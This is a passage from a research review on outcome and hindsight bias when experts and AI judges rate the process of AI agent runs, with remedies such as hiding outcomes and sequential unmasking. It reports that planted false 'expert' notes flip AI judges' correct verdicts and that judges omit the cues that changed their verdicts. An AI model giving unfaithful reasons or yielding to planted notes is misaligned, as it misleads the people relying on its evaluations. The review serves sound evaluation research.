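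The researchers measured hindsight bias as the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% correct is 10 points out of a possible 40, or a bias of 25%. People who knew 30% of the facts had a bias of 34%, while those who knew 90% had a bias of 5%. A different rule, which counted all the clues for and against each city, gave nearly the same results (38% and 5%), so the protection doesn't depend on how experts combine what they know.

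False knowledge also reduced the bias. Simulated people who were wrong about 5% of the facts they thought they knew had an average bias of 15.2%, while those who were wrong about 35% had a bias of 9.7%, although their original choices were less accurate. Part of this effect came from how facts were distributed in the city data, and it was half as large in a modified version of the simulation. It still matters for testing raters, because false beliefs can take the place of missing knowledge just as well as true ones, so a rater with a small outcome gap can still be badly wrong about the work.

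The evidence from people is weaker. Hertwig and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged which of two insurance applicants had higher blood pressure. Participants who had known more correct facts about the applicants showed slightly less bias after learning the answer (a correlation of −0.15).

RAFT also doesn't specify how readily experts fill in the facts they are missing. Filling in more of these facts increased the bias in the simulations, but nobody has established whether novices or experts do this more often. Experts are missing fewer facts but may be quicker to infer them. For example, an engineer who hears of a disk failure may take an ambiguous line in the log for a read error. This could explain why knowledge reduces bias in one study and increases it in another.

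The model's main limitation is that it describes how people recall a choice between two options, while most raters do something closer to judging how probable an outcome was. Blank and Nestler's *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias* uses a separate account, causal model theory, for those judgments.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Experts are good at explaining why things happen. According to Larrick and Feiler, experienced firefighters think about what caused a fire and what may follow, while novices pay more attention to features such as colour and heat. This is useful during a fire, but a good explanation of a result can make the result look inevitable.

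Roese and Vohs report that even surprising outcomes can increase hindsight bias if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. An experienced engineer will usually find such an explanation faster than a generalist. After the disk failure, the engineer may connect a small copying delay, the server's age and a warm night into a convincing story. The generalist might only say that disks sometimes fail, which is less informative but closer to what anyone knew beforehand.

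The engineer could also use this knowledge to think of reasons why the disk might have survived. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people seldom do this because they fixate on the one result that occurred and underestimate the role of chance, even though they can appreciate when looking ahead that many causes may lead to many results. No study here compares experts' explanations with novices' and then measures how much each explanation adds to the bias, so explaining the outcome is a plausible but unestablished reason for experts to do worse.

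Confidence may be another reason. People who find an answer easily may mistake that ease for a sign that they would have known it all along. Roese and Vohs distinguish between misremembering a prediction ("I said it would happen"), believing that an event was inevitable ("it had to happen") and believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). They suggest that expertise reduces memory errors but strengthens people's belief that they could have foreseen the event.

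The second experiment by Knoll and Arkes fits this suggestion, because people claimed more foresight on topics where they felt expert. The batting study also fits, because it measured memory. But poker players who considered themselves experts showed less hindsight bias, so feeling expert isn't always harmful. Its effect may depend on whether the feeling is accurate. Larrick and Feiler note that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time, and that claimed expertise is only modestly related to later performance.

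Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise protects people only in fields with clear and frequent feedback. They base this mainly on research into overconfidence, in which chess players, weather forecasters, accountants and insurers do well because they repeatedly learn how accurate they were. Judges, stockbrokers, political experts and clinical psychologists receive less feedback, and it is harder to interpret. Larrick and Feiler add that people can learn accurately from experience only if the task is predictable.

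The evidence on outcome bias doesn't fit this division neatly. Audit supervisors mark down sound investigations that find nothing, even though accounting is listed among the fields with good feedback. Judges are listed among the fields without it, yet knowing what a search found had no clear effect on their rulings about probable cause. Forensic professionals may wait years to learn whether a released offender commits another crime, and some never find out.

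A possible explanation is that people learn from feedback on the particular judgment they make. An auditor may learn every week whether the accounts contained an error, but seldom learns whether last week's rating of a junior colleague was fair. Judges and forensic specialists may not learn for years how a case turned out, but other people regularly challenge their reasoning. Weber and colleagues suggest that such scrutiny from colleagues, lawyers and judges may protect forensic professionals, though they didn't test this.

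Quickly telling raters of AI agents whether each run succeeded would therefore be the wrong kind of feedback. It could make them better at predicting success, but it could also encourage them to treat every failure as bad work. It would be more useful to show them how their ratings compare with those of people who didn't know the result.

### From forecasts to ratings of decisions

Less hindsight bias doesn't guarantee less outcome bias, because knowing the result can also change a rating directly, as it did for Baron and Hershey's participants. Suppose a generalist's outcome gap is 1 point, with 0.4 due to the failure seeming more likely in hindsight and 0.6 due to a direct reaction to the failure. An expert with the same direct reaction but no hindsight bias would still have a gap of 0.6.

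LeBourgeois and colleagues measured both kinds of judgment by asking the psychiatrists to rate the risk and then say whether the care had met the professional standard. Knowing about the suicide or the killing raised the risk ratings, but it didn't significantly change the verdicts on care in either case. Psychiatrists outside the forensic society were somewhat more likely to call the care negligent if they knew the outcome. LeBourgeois and colleagues calculated that they would have needed almost three times as many of these psychiatrists for differences of that size to be significant.

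The study therefore can't tell us whether forensic expertise protects verdicts about care. But it shows that estimates of risk can change without an equally clear change in the verdict, as with the judges who ruled on car searches.

Few of the medical studies that compared more and less experienced doctors could have detected a difference in outcome bias, so they leave open whether the more experienced doctors were less biased.

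The evidence so far suggests several conditions under which expertise should reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse.

| Condition | Expected effect of expertise | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| The expert made a judgment before the outcome and has to recall it | Less hindsight bias | Tested with batting and poker, and supported |
| The expert has to judge as if the outcome were unknown, with only general knowledge to help | None, or more hindsight bias | Tested: no effect in poker, more bias with the baseball essay |
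| The expert regularly makes this exact kind of judgment | Less hindsight bias | Tested in two studies of forensic specialists, but neither isolated practice as the cause |
| The expert firmly knows how rare the outcome is | Less bias of both kinds | Not tested directly; doctors' ratings in the headache case are consistent with it |
| The record is ambiguous and the expert can easily explain the result | More bias of both kinds | Not tested as a comparison between experts and novices |
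| The expert feels sure of having known the answer | More hindsight bias | Tested: self-rated expertise had opposite effects in two studies, and artificially induced expertise had none |
| The expert gets frequent feedback on the fairness of ratings | Less outcome bias | Not tested |

More than one condition can apply to the same person. Suppose two engineers rate the failed database move. Both know the field and can easily explain why a disk failed. The first builds databases but has never reviewed anyone else's work. The second reviews failed moves every week, and colleagues check those reviews against ratings from people who don't know the result. Because the second engineer practises the exact task and gets feedback on it, I would not expect both to show the same outcome gap.

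 No study has yet compared two such reviewers.

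## What is known about experts who rate AI systems

We found no experiment that randomises the outcome shown to experts who rate AI systems, although our search was too narrow to rule one out. In the closest studies, either every expert knew the result or the raters weren't experts. A direct test would give domain experts and generalists the log of one AI agent's run, with a good or bad ending assigned at random, and ask them to score the steps. Another group would score the same steps without seeing an ending. Van Sassen and colleagues randomised the ending in this way for supervisors who rated trainee doctors.

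### Clinicians who knew the diagnosis

The audit by Chen and colleagues comes closest to addressing this question, because clinicians rated each step of an AI system's work separately from its final diagnosis. Of the 300 cases, 96 came from a cardiology ward in China, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 from a set of teaching cases. At each stage, the AI system advised on tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital, using only the evidence available by then.

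Ten annotators with clinical backgrounds scored a sample of 300 runs, with three annotators per run. They rated every decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The harm score covered what could foreseeably happen if someone followed the advice, and a decision with a harm score of 2 or more counted as "potentially unsafe". The final score was the median of the three annotators' scores, but a senior physician decided if the scores were far apart or an annotator disputed an important action.

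| Source of the cases | Correctly diagnosed runs with a potentially unsafe decision | Correctly diagnosed runs with an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| American database | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Teaching cases | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The intervals around these figures are wide (43% to 67% for the first), but the clinicians were clearly willing to fault a process that ended well. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, yet 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault in the hospital cases, at 42%, was leaving out something urgent. A log doesn't list tests that nobody ordered, so a rater needs to know what should have been done to notice such omissions.

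This doesn't show that the clinicians ignored the result. Each clinician saw the patient's documented diagnosis first, then unlocked the stages one by one and couldn't change a score after submitting it. They therefore didn't know the AI system's final answer when they scored its earlier decisions, but they could often guess it. At 87.4% of the intermediate decisions in the hospital cases, the system's working diagnosis already matched the documented one.

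Knowing the diagnosis could have distorted the scores in either direction. A rater who knows that the patient had a blocked artery may find the early signs obvious and judge a missing test too harshly, or may forgive the omission because the AI system was already on the right track. We can't tell whether hindsight raised or lowered the 55.2%, because the annotators, the senior physicians and the AI judge (a language model that scored all 1,289 runs) all had the diagnosis. Measuring the bias would require a group that rated the decisions without the diagnosis.

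Chen and colleagues did write rules against hindsight into the AI judge's prompt:

- Judge each decision on the evidence available at that stage.
- Accept any alternative that is clinically defensible.
- Don't penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Call the potential harm moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient, and not just because the diagnosis differs.

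The prompt also includes a rule that the final diagnosis doesn't make every earlier uncertainty an error. These rules would make sense for human raters too, but nobody compared the judge's scores with and without them.

Even with the rules, the AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference scores. When the judge rated the harm as severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71% of the time. The clinicians had seen the same diagnoses, so hindsight alone does not explain the gap. AI judges also differ in strictness. In one subset of correctly diagnosed hospital runs, the main judge found a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did in 74.5%.

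The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. In a pilot, all ten rated the same 50 decisions, each of which was the first error the audit had flagged in a run. Their agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm had a kappa of only 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of all ratings were "harmful", two clinicians would agree 58% of the time at that kappa, compared with 50% by chance. Kappa was 0.04 for whether a decision was unacceptable.

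The pilot left out plainly good decisions, which people agree on more easily, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for a whole run. Agreement on harm was still poor in the main audit, at 0.23 on a similar scale. A single clinician's harm score is therefore weak evidence about a decision, whether or not the clinician knows the result.

### Why process scores leave more room for the result

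Raters also disagree about process in work that needs no medical training. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an automatic judge for agents that browse websites, fill in forms and shop for a user. To check it, they had at least two contract annotators score each of 106 runs. Every annotator saw the whole run and rated both outcome and process. For outcome, they judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. For process, they gave a score from 0 to 1 on a list of criteria, and 0.8 or more counted as a success.

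Agreement between annotators (kappa) was between 0.53 and 0.57 on outcome, but only between 0.36 and 0.45 on process. The cut-off may explain part of the difference, since annotators who gave 0.78 and 0.82 would count as disagreeing. But process questions also tend to leave more to judgment than outcome questions, such as whether the product is in the basket. Suppose an agent tries two searches on a shop's website and then moves to another shop. Whether two searches were enough is a matter of opinion, and they look efficient if the agent finds the product at the second shop but lazy if it finds nothing.

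When a log could justify any score from three to six, the outcome can move the rating by up to three points without the rater contradicting the log. A precise criterion that leaves only five or six as defensible scores limits that shift to one point. The emergency physicians' ratings fit this account, since the outcome affected them most when the care was middling.

The agreement figures don't measure outcome bias, and shared bias may even have raised them. Both annotators of a run saw the same ending, so they would agree more if both marked down the steps of a failed run. If they had just copied the outcome into the process score, they would have agreed about equally often on both. They agreed less often on process, which suggests that they were also judging something else, but the study can't establish how much the outcome influenced them.

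Rosset and colleagues' criteria separate failures outside an agent's control from its own mistakes. An agent keeps its process points if a login wall stops it or the product has sold out, but loses points for faulty reasoning, invented facts or giving up after one failed attempt. On 597 web tasks from the WebTailBench benchmark, the automatic judge passed a GPT-5 agent's process in 63.5% of runs and its outcome in 39.9%. By that judge's standards, at least 23.6% of the runs had a good process but a failed outcome, and an outcome-biased rater would underrate the process in those runs.

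The automatic judge also writes its criteria from the task, before it has any information about the run. When a model wrote the criteria and applied them in a single step, it tailored them to what the agent had done. Human raters might likewise decide only after a failure that a certain check was essential. Better criteria accounted for roughly half of the judge's gain in agreement with people.

After scoring a run by themselves, the contract annotators saw the automatic judge's verdict and scores, said whether they agreed, and could revise their own verdicts. They reversed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure after the judge flagged a problem they had missed. Many of these reversals were probably improvements. But the annotators saw only the judge's real verdicts, so we don't know how often they would have accepted a false one.

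### Checking an answer after seeing it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. A rater who knows that a run failed before opening its log already has a conclusion and may look for evidence to support it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a similar situation, in which people checked an AI system's answer after seeing it. Participants knew only that the system was right most of the time, so the answer wasn't an outcome in the sense used so far.

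In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the chatbot's answers.

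Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis, these participants were more accurate on questions that the chatbot got wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

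When a system is wrong, good research should on average lower a person's confidence in its answer, even if the person reasonably started out trusting it because it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any detail of the answer, even one that didn't support the conclusion. Another possibility is that web searches turn up misleading material on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

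Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the AI answer made people less accurate. Still, the main experiment is a reason to doubt that extra time with a log will correct a rater's first impression, since the rater may spend that time confirming it.

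What people hear about a system beforehand can also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 online workers use a chatbot after reading a description that oversold it, undersold it, or did neither. Those who read the flattering description rated the chatbot's usefulness and intelligence higher at first. Three tasks with the chatbot narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The participants were ordinary users, and we don't know whether experts would have revised their opinions further.

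In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked participants about their medical, legal and constructed-language experience, none of which predicted better answers. But the researchers hadn't recruited participants for their expertise. They also tested whether legal experience, for example, helped across all 48 questions, including those about surgery, so the analysis doesn't show how a lawyer would do on legal questions.

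### The shrinking knowledge advantage of experts

An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People who could question a chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. This suggested that people can get reliable answers from a system they can't fully check.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found a less hopeful explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly, and a replication showed the same pattern. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest, which would improve the results without anyone evaluating the chatbot's reasoning. The pattern doesn't prove this, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. But if the explanation is right, the success depended on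 people knowing things that the chatbot didn't.

An expert's advantage can shrink quickly as models improve. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and an expert catches 40% of its errors without rejecting any right answers. The expert raises accuracy by ten percentage points, to 85%. If a later model is right 95% of the time and the expert catches only 10% of its errors, the expert adds half a point, for a total of 95.5%. Recchia and colleagues used OpenAI models from 2023, so on factual questions much of the advantage has probably disappeared already.

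An expert who can no longer tell whether the steps are sound is in much the same position as a rater who has only skimmed the log, so a failure should lower their confidence more than it would if they could judge the steps. This justifies a larger outcome gap, but it also means the expert's process rating gives the developer less information beyond the result itself.

Experts may not notice when they can no longer judge an AI system's work. A database engineer who can't judge an advanced agent's migration plan can still explain fluently why it failed. The engineer would then lack the independent knowledge that protects against hindsight bias but still have the skill at explaining results, which may increase that bias. I expect outcome bias to get worse in that situation, though nobody has tested this.

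Experts also contribute knowledge of their own workplace. Chen and colleagues want each hospital's own clinicians to approve the standards because acceptable actions, treatment deadlines and thresholds for harm reflect local practice. A model that can supply more medical facts than those clinicians would still need information about which delays their hospital considers unacceptable.

Specific knowledge also matters in feedback. In another part of their audit, Chen and colleagues gave AI systems feedback after a first error. When told only that their decision was rejected, the systems fixed the error in 24.8% of cases, hardly more than the 24.0% without any feedback. A correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason raised this to 73.6%. However, within the next two stages, the systems made new potentially unsafe decisions after 30.2% of these corrections, compared with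 19.7% of the bare rejections. A language model drafted the corrections, so the experiment shows the value of detailed feedback but not of human experts in particular.

### Outcome bias in AI judges

If experts can no longer judge the work, developers may rely more on AI judges. We found no experiment in which AI judges scored the same process once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. The nearest test, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), examines what AI agents learn from luck. It fixed the quality of a decision and varied only how it turned out, much as Baron and Hershey had done with people.

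Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools that differed only in reliability. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of several hundred earlier runs, and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which either worked or failed because of a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the tools' full record and the previous result, and chose a tool for the next run. The record was long enough that one more failure didn't change which tool was better.

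After an unlucky failure, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases if they had read the lesson from that failure, but in only 0.4% if they had read an irrelevant note instead. Learning that the last run had failed therefore had almost no effect unless the models also read a written interpretation of the failure. An unlucky failure could bias raters' scores for the next run in the same way if they first read a colleague's comments on the failed one.

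Nakayashiki tried two other ways of asking for the lesson. One added advice to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

| Chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure | Standard lesson | Lesson from neutral instruction | Lesson with advice about luck | Irrelevant note |
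|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

The other five models did better, and Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a standard lesson from an unlucky failure. Lucky successes of the worse tool had a small effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and almost none on the other models.

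Some of the wrong choices may have been sensible caution. When the record had no information on whether failures were independent, a recent failure could have meant that the tool was currently broken, and the effect was 18.1 percentage points. When the record ruled this out, the effect fell to 4.2 points. The experiment also measured a choice about the next run rather than a score for the last one.

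Other research suggests that models struggle to ignore later information. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. When Chen and colleagues gave AI systems a patient's complete record but asked for the decision at an earlier stage, the systems explicitly relied on results that didn't exist yet in 51.2% of cases. An AI judge that reads a whole log before scoring a step in the middle might make the same mistake.

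AI judges also give weight to other people's verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that could directly inspect a database migration done by an agent. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge gave the migration a score of 0.99. The other had also received a false verdict, supposedly from an expert who had screened the run, and it failed the migration with a score of 0.70. *Grounded but Not Immune* attributes the difference to too much trust in the supposed expert. An outcome-biased human verdict could mislead an AI judge in the same way.

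Telling the judge to ignore such information may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether information about earlier scores influences AI judges. It tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect there.

The judges' written reasons don't reliably reveal the problem either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favoured answers with a recent date or an expert's name attached. On one benchmark, Gemma-3-27B never mentioned the date in its reasons and Qwen3-235B mentioned it in only 5% of cases, although the dates had changed some of their verdicts. The Rotterdam supervisors' comments also almost never mentioned the outcome that had lowered their scores.

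## Hiding the outcome, delaying it, or warning raters about it

Raters' explanations seldom reveal that an outcome changed their score, so a manager has to prevent outcome bias instead of looking for it afterwards. The manager can hide the result, as Plaum and colleagues did for some of the doctors in their study, or reveal it only after the rater has scored the process. If raters know the result from the start, warnings, written exercises or fixed criteria may limit its influence.

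### Removing the result and its traces

Deleting the last line of a log isn't enough to make a rating outcome-blind. In the database example, a rater could also learn about the outage from:

- test results or monitoring alerts attached to the run
- a later message, such as a complaint from the shop's owner
- a file name or ticket title that contains the word "outage"
- a gap of several hours between two timestamps
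- the fact that the run came from a queue of failures

Cutting the log off at the step under review is safer than editing the complete log, because the shortened log contains nothing that happened later. A program can easily release the steps one at a time. The rater should still see the immediate response to each step.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested how much knowing the result helps an AI judge. In 1,255 runs, coding agents tried to write tests for known bugs. Each test had to fail on the faulty code, pass after the real fix and still fail after an unrelated change. The agents could run their tests only on the faulty code. The judge, Qwen3-32B, then rated the quality of their work.

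Without the result, the judge scored a run with a good test above a run without one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers told it how the submitted test had behaved on the faulty code, this rose to 83%. Most of this gain came from information the pipeline already had and could store without telling the judge. A statistical model that used only the result and the cost of each run also reached 83%. Adding the judge's blind scores raised this to about 88%, and adding the scores it gave when told the result did no better.

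Yan and colleagues also replaced all raw tool outputs with placeholders, which made no clear difference to this judge's accuracy. The judge could still read the agents' own accounts of their work and may have relied on them. Removing the test logs doesn't hide the result if the agent's comment that all tests now pass is still there.

The selection of runs can reveal as much about outcomes as the log. If raters receive only failed runs, hiding the endings is pointless. Adding one successful run for each failed one fixes this but doubles the reading. Notes from earlier reviewers must also be removed. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, a false note about an expert's earlier verdict made AI judges reverse up to 40% of the verdicts they had otherwise got right. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run made them reverse about 10%.

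### Guessing a hidden result

Experts may guess a hidden outcome from clues that a generalist would miss. If an agent ends a run by listing a disk's error counts, a database engineer may realise that the disk failed, while a generalist may see only another command. We found no study that compares how often experts and generalists guess a hidden result, but the doctors and midwives in the study by Reif and colleagues had some success picking out the worse-off babies from the heart rate recordings alone.

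That kind of guess does no harm, because it uses information that was available at the time of the decision. But if raters can guess the outcome from later events, the outcome has leaked. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes this problem in trials that courts split in two so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the injury. Jurors can still assume that someone was hurt, because there is a trial, and they may see the plaintiff in a wheelchair.

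Hiding the outcome can leave much of the bias in place if raters can still guess it from other clues. Suppose raters who know the outcome score the same decision one point higher after a success than after a failure, and raters who aren't told the outcome treat their best guess as certain. If they guess 80% of successes and 80% of failures correctly, 80% of ratings shift in the usual direction and 20% in the opposite one, which leaves a gap of 0.6 points.

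To check whether edited logs still give away the results, a manager can ask one group of experts to guess the results from those logs, and another group to guess from logs that stop right after the agent's last decision. If the first group does better, the editing has left in clues about the results. Generalists are unsuitable for this check if experts will do the rating.

Even if the outcome is hidden perfectly, a rater who never hears of a failure may never notice that the agent checked the wrong disk.

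### Scoring first and learning the result later

Forensic scientists use a procedure called sequential unmasking, which releases information in stages. An examiner first analyses and documents a fingerprint from the crime scene, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner is asked to state a level of confidence, and can then change the first analysis only within limits. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory moved towards this order partly because of the Mayfield case, a mistaken identification to which circular reasoning contributed.

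An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet that helps laboratories do this in casework.

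There is good evidence that such a procedure is needed. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. But we found no trial that measured how much sequential unmasking improves real casework.

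The same procedure could work for an AI agent's trajectory, such as the failed database move.

| What the rater sees | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| The request, the agent's permissions and the scoring criteria | Any question about the criteria |
| The backup and the message confirming it | 6 out of 7 |
| A disk check that passed, with three damaged sectors where the maker allows ten | 5 out of 7, with a note that it was reasonable to continue |
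| The copied tables and matching row counts | 6 out of 7 |
| The switch to the new server and its immediate response | Process rating of 6, high confidence, 2% chance of failure within a day; the software locks these entries |
| The disk failure and the outage until noon | A second rating, with a reason for any change |

The second rating should stay at six, even if the rater now wants to lower it to three because of the damaged sectors. The rater saw them before the failure and judged it reasonable to continue, and the failure added no new information about the process.

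Suppose the failure leads the rater to compare serial numbers and discover that the agent had checked the old disk instead of the new one. The rater had overlooked a real mistake, which justifies a lower second rating. Someone should then compare the serial numbers in successful runs too.

Releasing the evidence in stages can't protect raters from outcome bias if they know the outcome from the start. The clinicians who audited AI diagnoses for Chen and colleagues were in this position.

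Judging a decision before learning its outcome doesn't guarantee an unbiased judgment afterwards. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this and other remedies with their story of the farmer and the flood. The table shows how much a fatal flood raised ratings of blame and deserved punishment, measured as Cohen's *d*.

| What participants did | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending (first experiment) | 0.70 | 1.18 |
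| Read one ending (later experiment) | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Estimated the odds of a flood before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the risk had been 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Compared a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The early estimate reduced the effect on blame only from 0.70 to 0.56, a change that could easily be due to chance. In a second story, about a speeding driver, it didn't reduce the effect on blame. Participants had estimated the odds beforehand but had not rated the farmer's conduct, so the experiment doesn't test a locked process rating. It does suggest that the second rating will often be biased. Training should therefore use the locked rating unless the rater has documented a new fact about the process.

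Delaying the result requires a second rating and software that stops raters from going back to the first one. The delay fails if colleagues tell them the result early. Raters might also start giving cautious, middling scores to avoid embarrassment when they see the result.

Grading before seeing the machine's score also helps when people work alongside an AI judge, because it keeps that score from swaying them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

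### Telling raters to ignore the outcome

Warning raters is easy, but the evidence that it works is poor. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, surveyed research on hindsight bias and concluded that warnings, clearer instructions, money, feedback and group discussion do not reduce it.

Conklin describes several instructions that failed with mock jurors. In one study, telling them to think of other ways events could have turned out had no effect. In a patent case, an instruction to disregard the inventor's solution when judging how obvious it had been also had no effect. In a study about an auditor's negligence, a general description of hindsight bias failed, but a longer warning succeeded. It listed facts that the auditor couldn't have known, such as a deepening recession, and stated that using them would be unfair.

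Conklin suspected that most warnings fail because people get them after reading the case. In an experiment, 132 online participants read about a harmful prank or a political rally that led to two killings, then estimated how likely the harm had been. The average estimate was 56.0% without a warning and 41.9% with a warning before the case.

This result is weaker evidence for early warnings than it seems. The successful warning about the auditor came after the case, so timing can't be the whole explanation. Conklin's experiment also had no group that judged the case without knowing about the harm. If such a group had estimated 50%, the warning would have made people too lenient.

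The findings may differ because outcomes influence people for different reasons. Some raters believe the outcome should count, as most participants in the heart operation replication did. Explaining what the score measures can correct that belief, which may be why one sentence helped the students in the study by Weber and colleagues. Other raters already try to ignore the outcome but can't recover the uncertainty they would have felt without it, so repeating the instruction does little. Neither reason fully explains why the instruction in the patent case failed, since that instruction was also specific.

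Warnings can also make raters ignore useful information. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested a one-line warning on an AI judge that had received a note contradicting its verdict. With the warning, the judge reversed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%.

Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time without a note. The contradicting note would lower its accuracy to 71.6%, or to 78.4% if the warning were added. The warning would do more harm than good only if the judge's accuracy without a note were below about 58%. Removing the note would be better than adding the warning, because accuracy would stay at 80%.

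### Considering the opposite result

A more active remedy is to have raters explain how the same steps could have led to the opposite result. After the disk failure, a rater might write that most disks with three damaged sectors keep working for years. After a success, the rater would write how the move could have failed.

Gordon calls writing down alternative outcomes the most consistently successful way to reduce hindsight bias, although it doesn't eliminate it. Merely asking people to consider alternatives has no effect. A few alternatives are enough, and people who have to list many may struggle and conclude that nothing else could have happened. A domain expert should find two or three plausible alternatives more easily than a generalist, so this remedy may suit experts well.

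Kneer and Skoczeń gave members of the public the alternative outcome instead of asking them to invent one, and this roughly halved the actual outcome's effect on blame. However, the technique didn't work for professional judges who evaluated auditors. Gordon reports a conjecture that judges become unwilling to consider other possibilities because they are used to reasoning backwards from known results. Full-time raters of finished AI runs may develop the same habit.

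Judges who know the outcome can still overcome the bias. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (1997) reports that one of the methods it tested brought such judges' ratings to about the same level as those of judges who didn't know the outcome.

### Writing the criteria first

*The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* warns about unclear criteria in studies that score old patient files. An assessor who knows the patient later had a serious cardiac event may be more inclined to call the patient's history "highly suspicious".

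Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* advises hospitals to have a screener write questions about the care in each case, such as whether a surgeon should have arranged a CT scan before operating. Specific questions keep reviewers focused on the process, but they can also reveal the result. A reviewer asked whether four hours was too long to wait before correcting a patient's potassium will suspect that the delay harmed the patient. The screener should therefore write the questions without knowing the result, and ask the same ones about similar cases that ended well.

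Nobody can foresee every criterion. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria as they grade because some criteria depend on the outputs they see. A pipeline can allow for this by collecting proposed changes, adopting them only between batches, and rescoring earlier runs, both successful and failed.

Using explicit criteria does little to protect raters who already know the verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* required an AI judge to derive the task's criteria and cite evidence for each one. When given a misleading note, the judge still reversed 16% of its correct verdicts, compared with 18% without this requirement.

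### Learning from results without scoring them

The main objection to hiding results is that raters learn from them. Seeing a failure can help raters notice what they missed and give more specific feedback. Henriksen and Kaplan, in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, treat hindsight bias as part of a broader process in which people rapidly update their knowledge. But they warn that investigators miss important lessons if they trace someone's decisions back from a known outcome without asking why those decisions made sense at the time.

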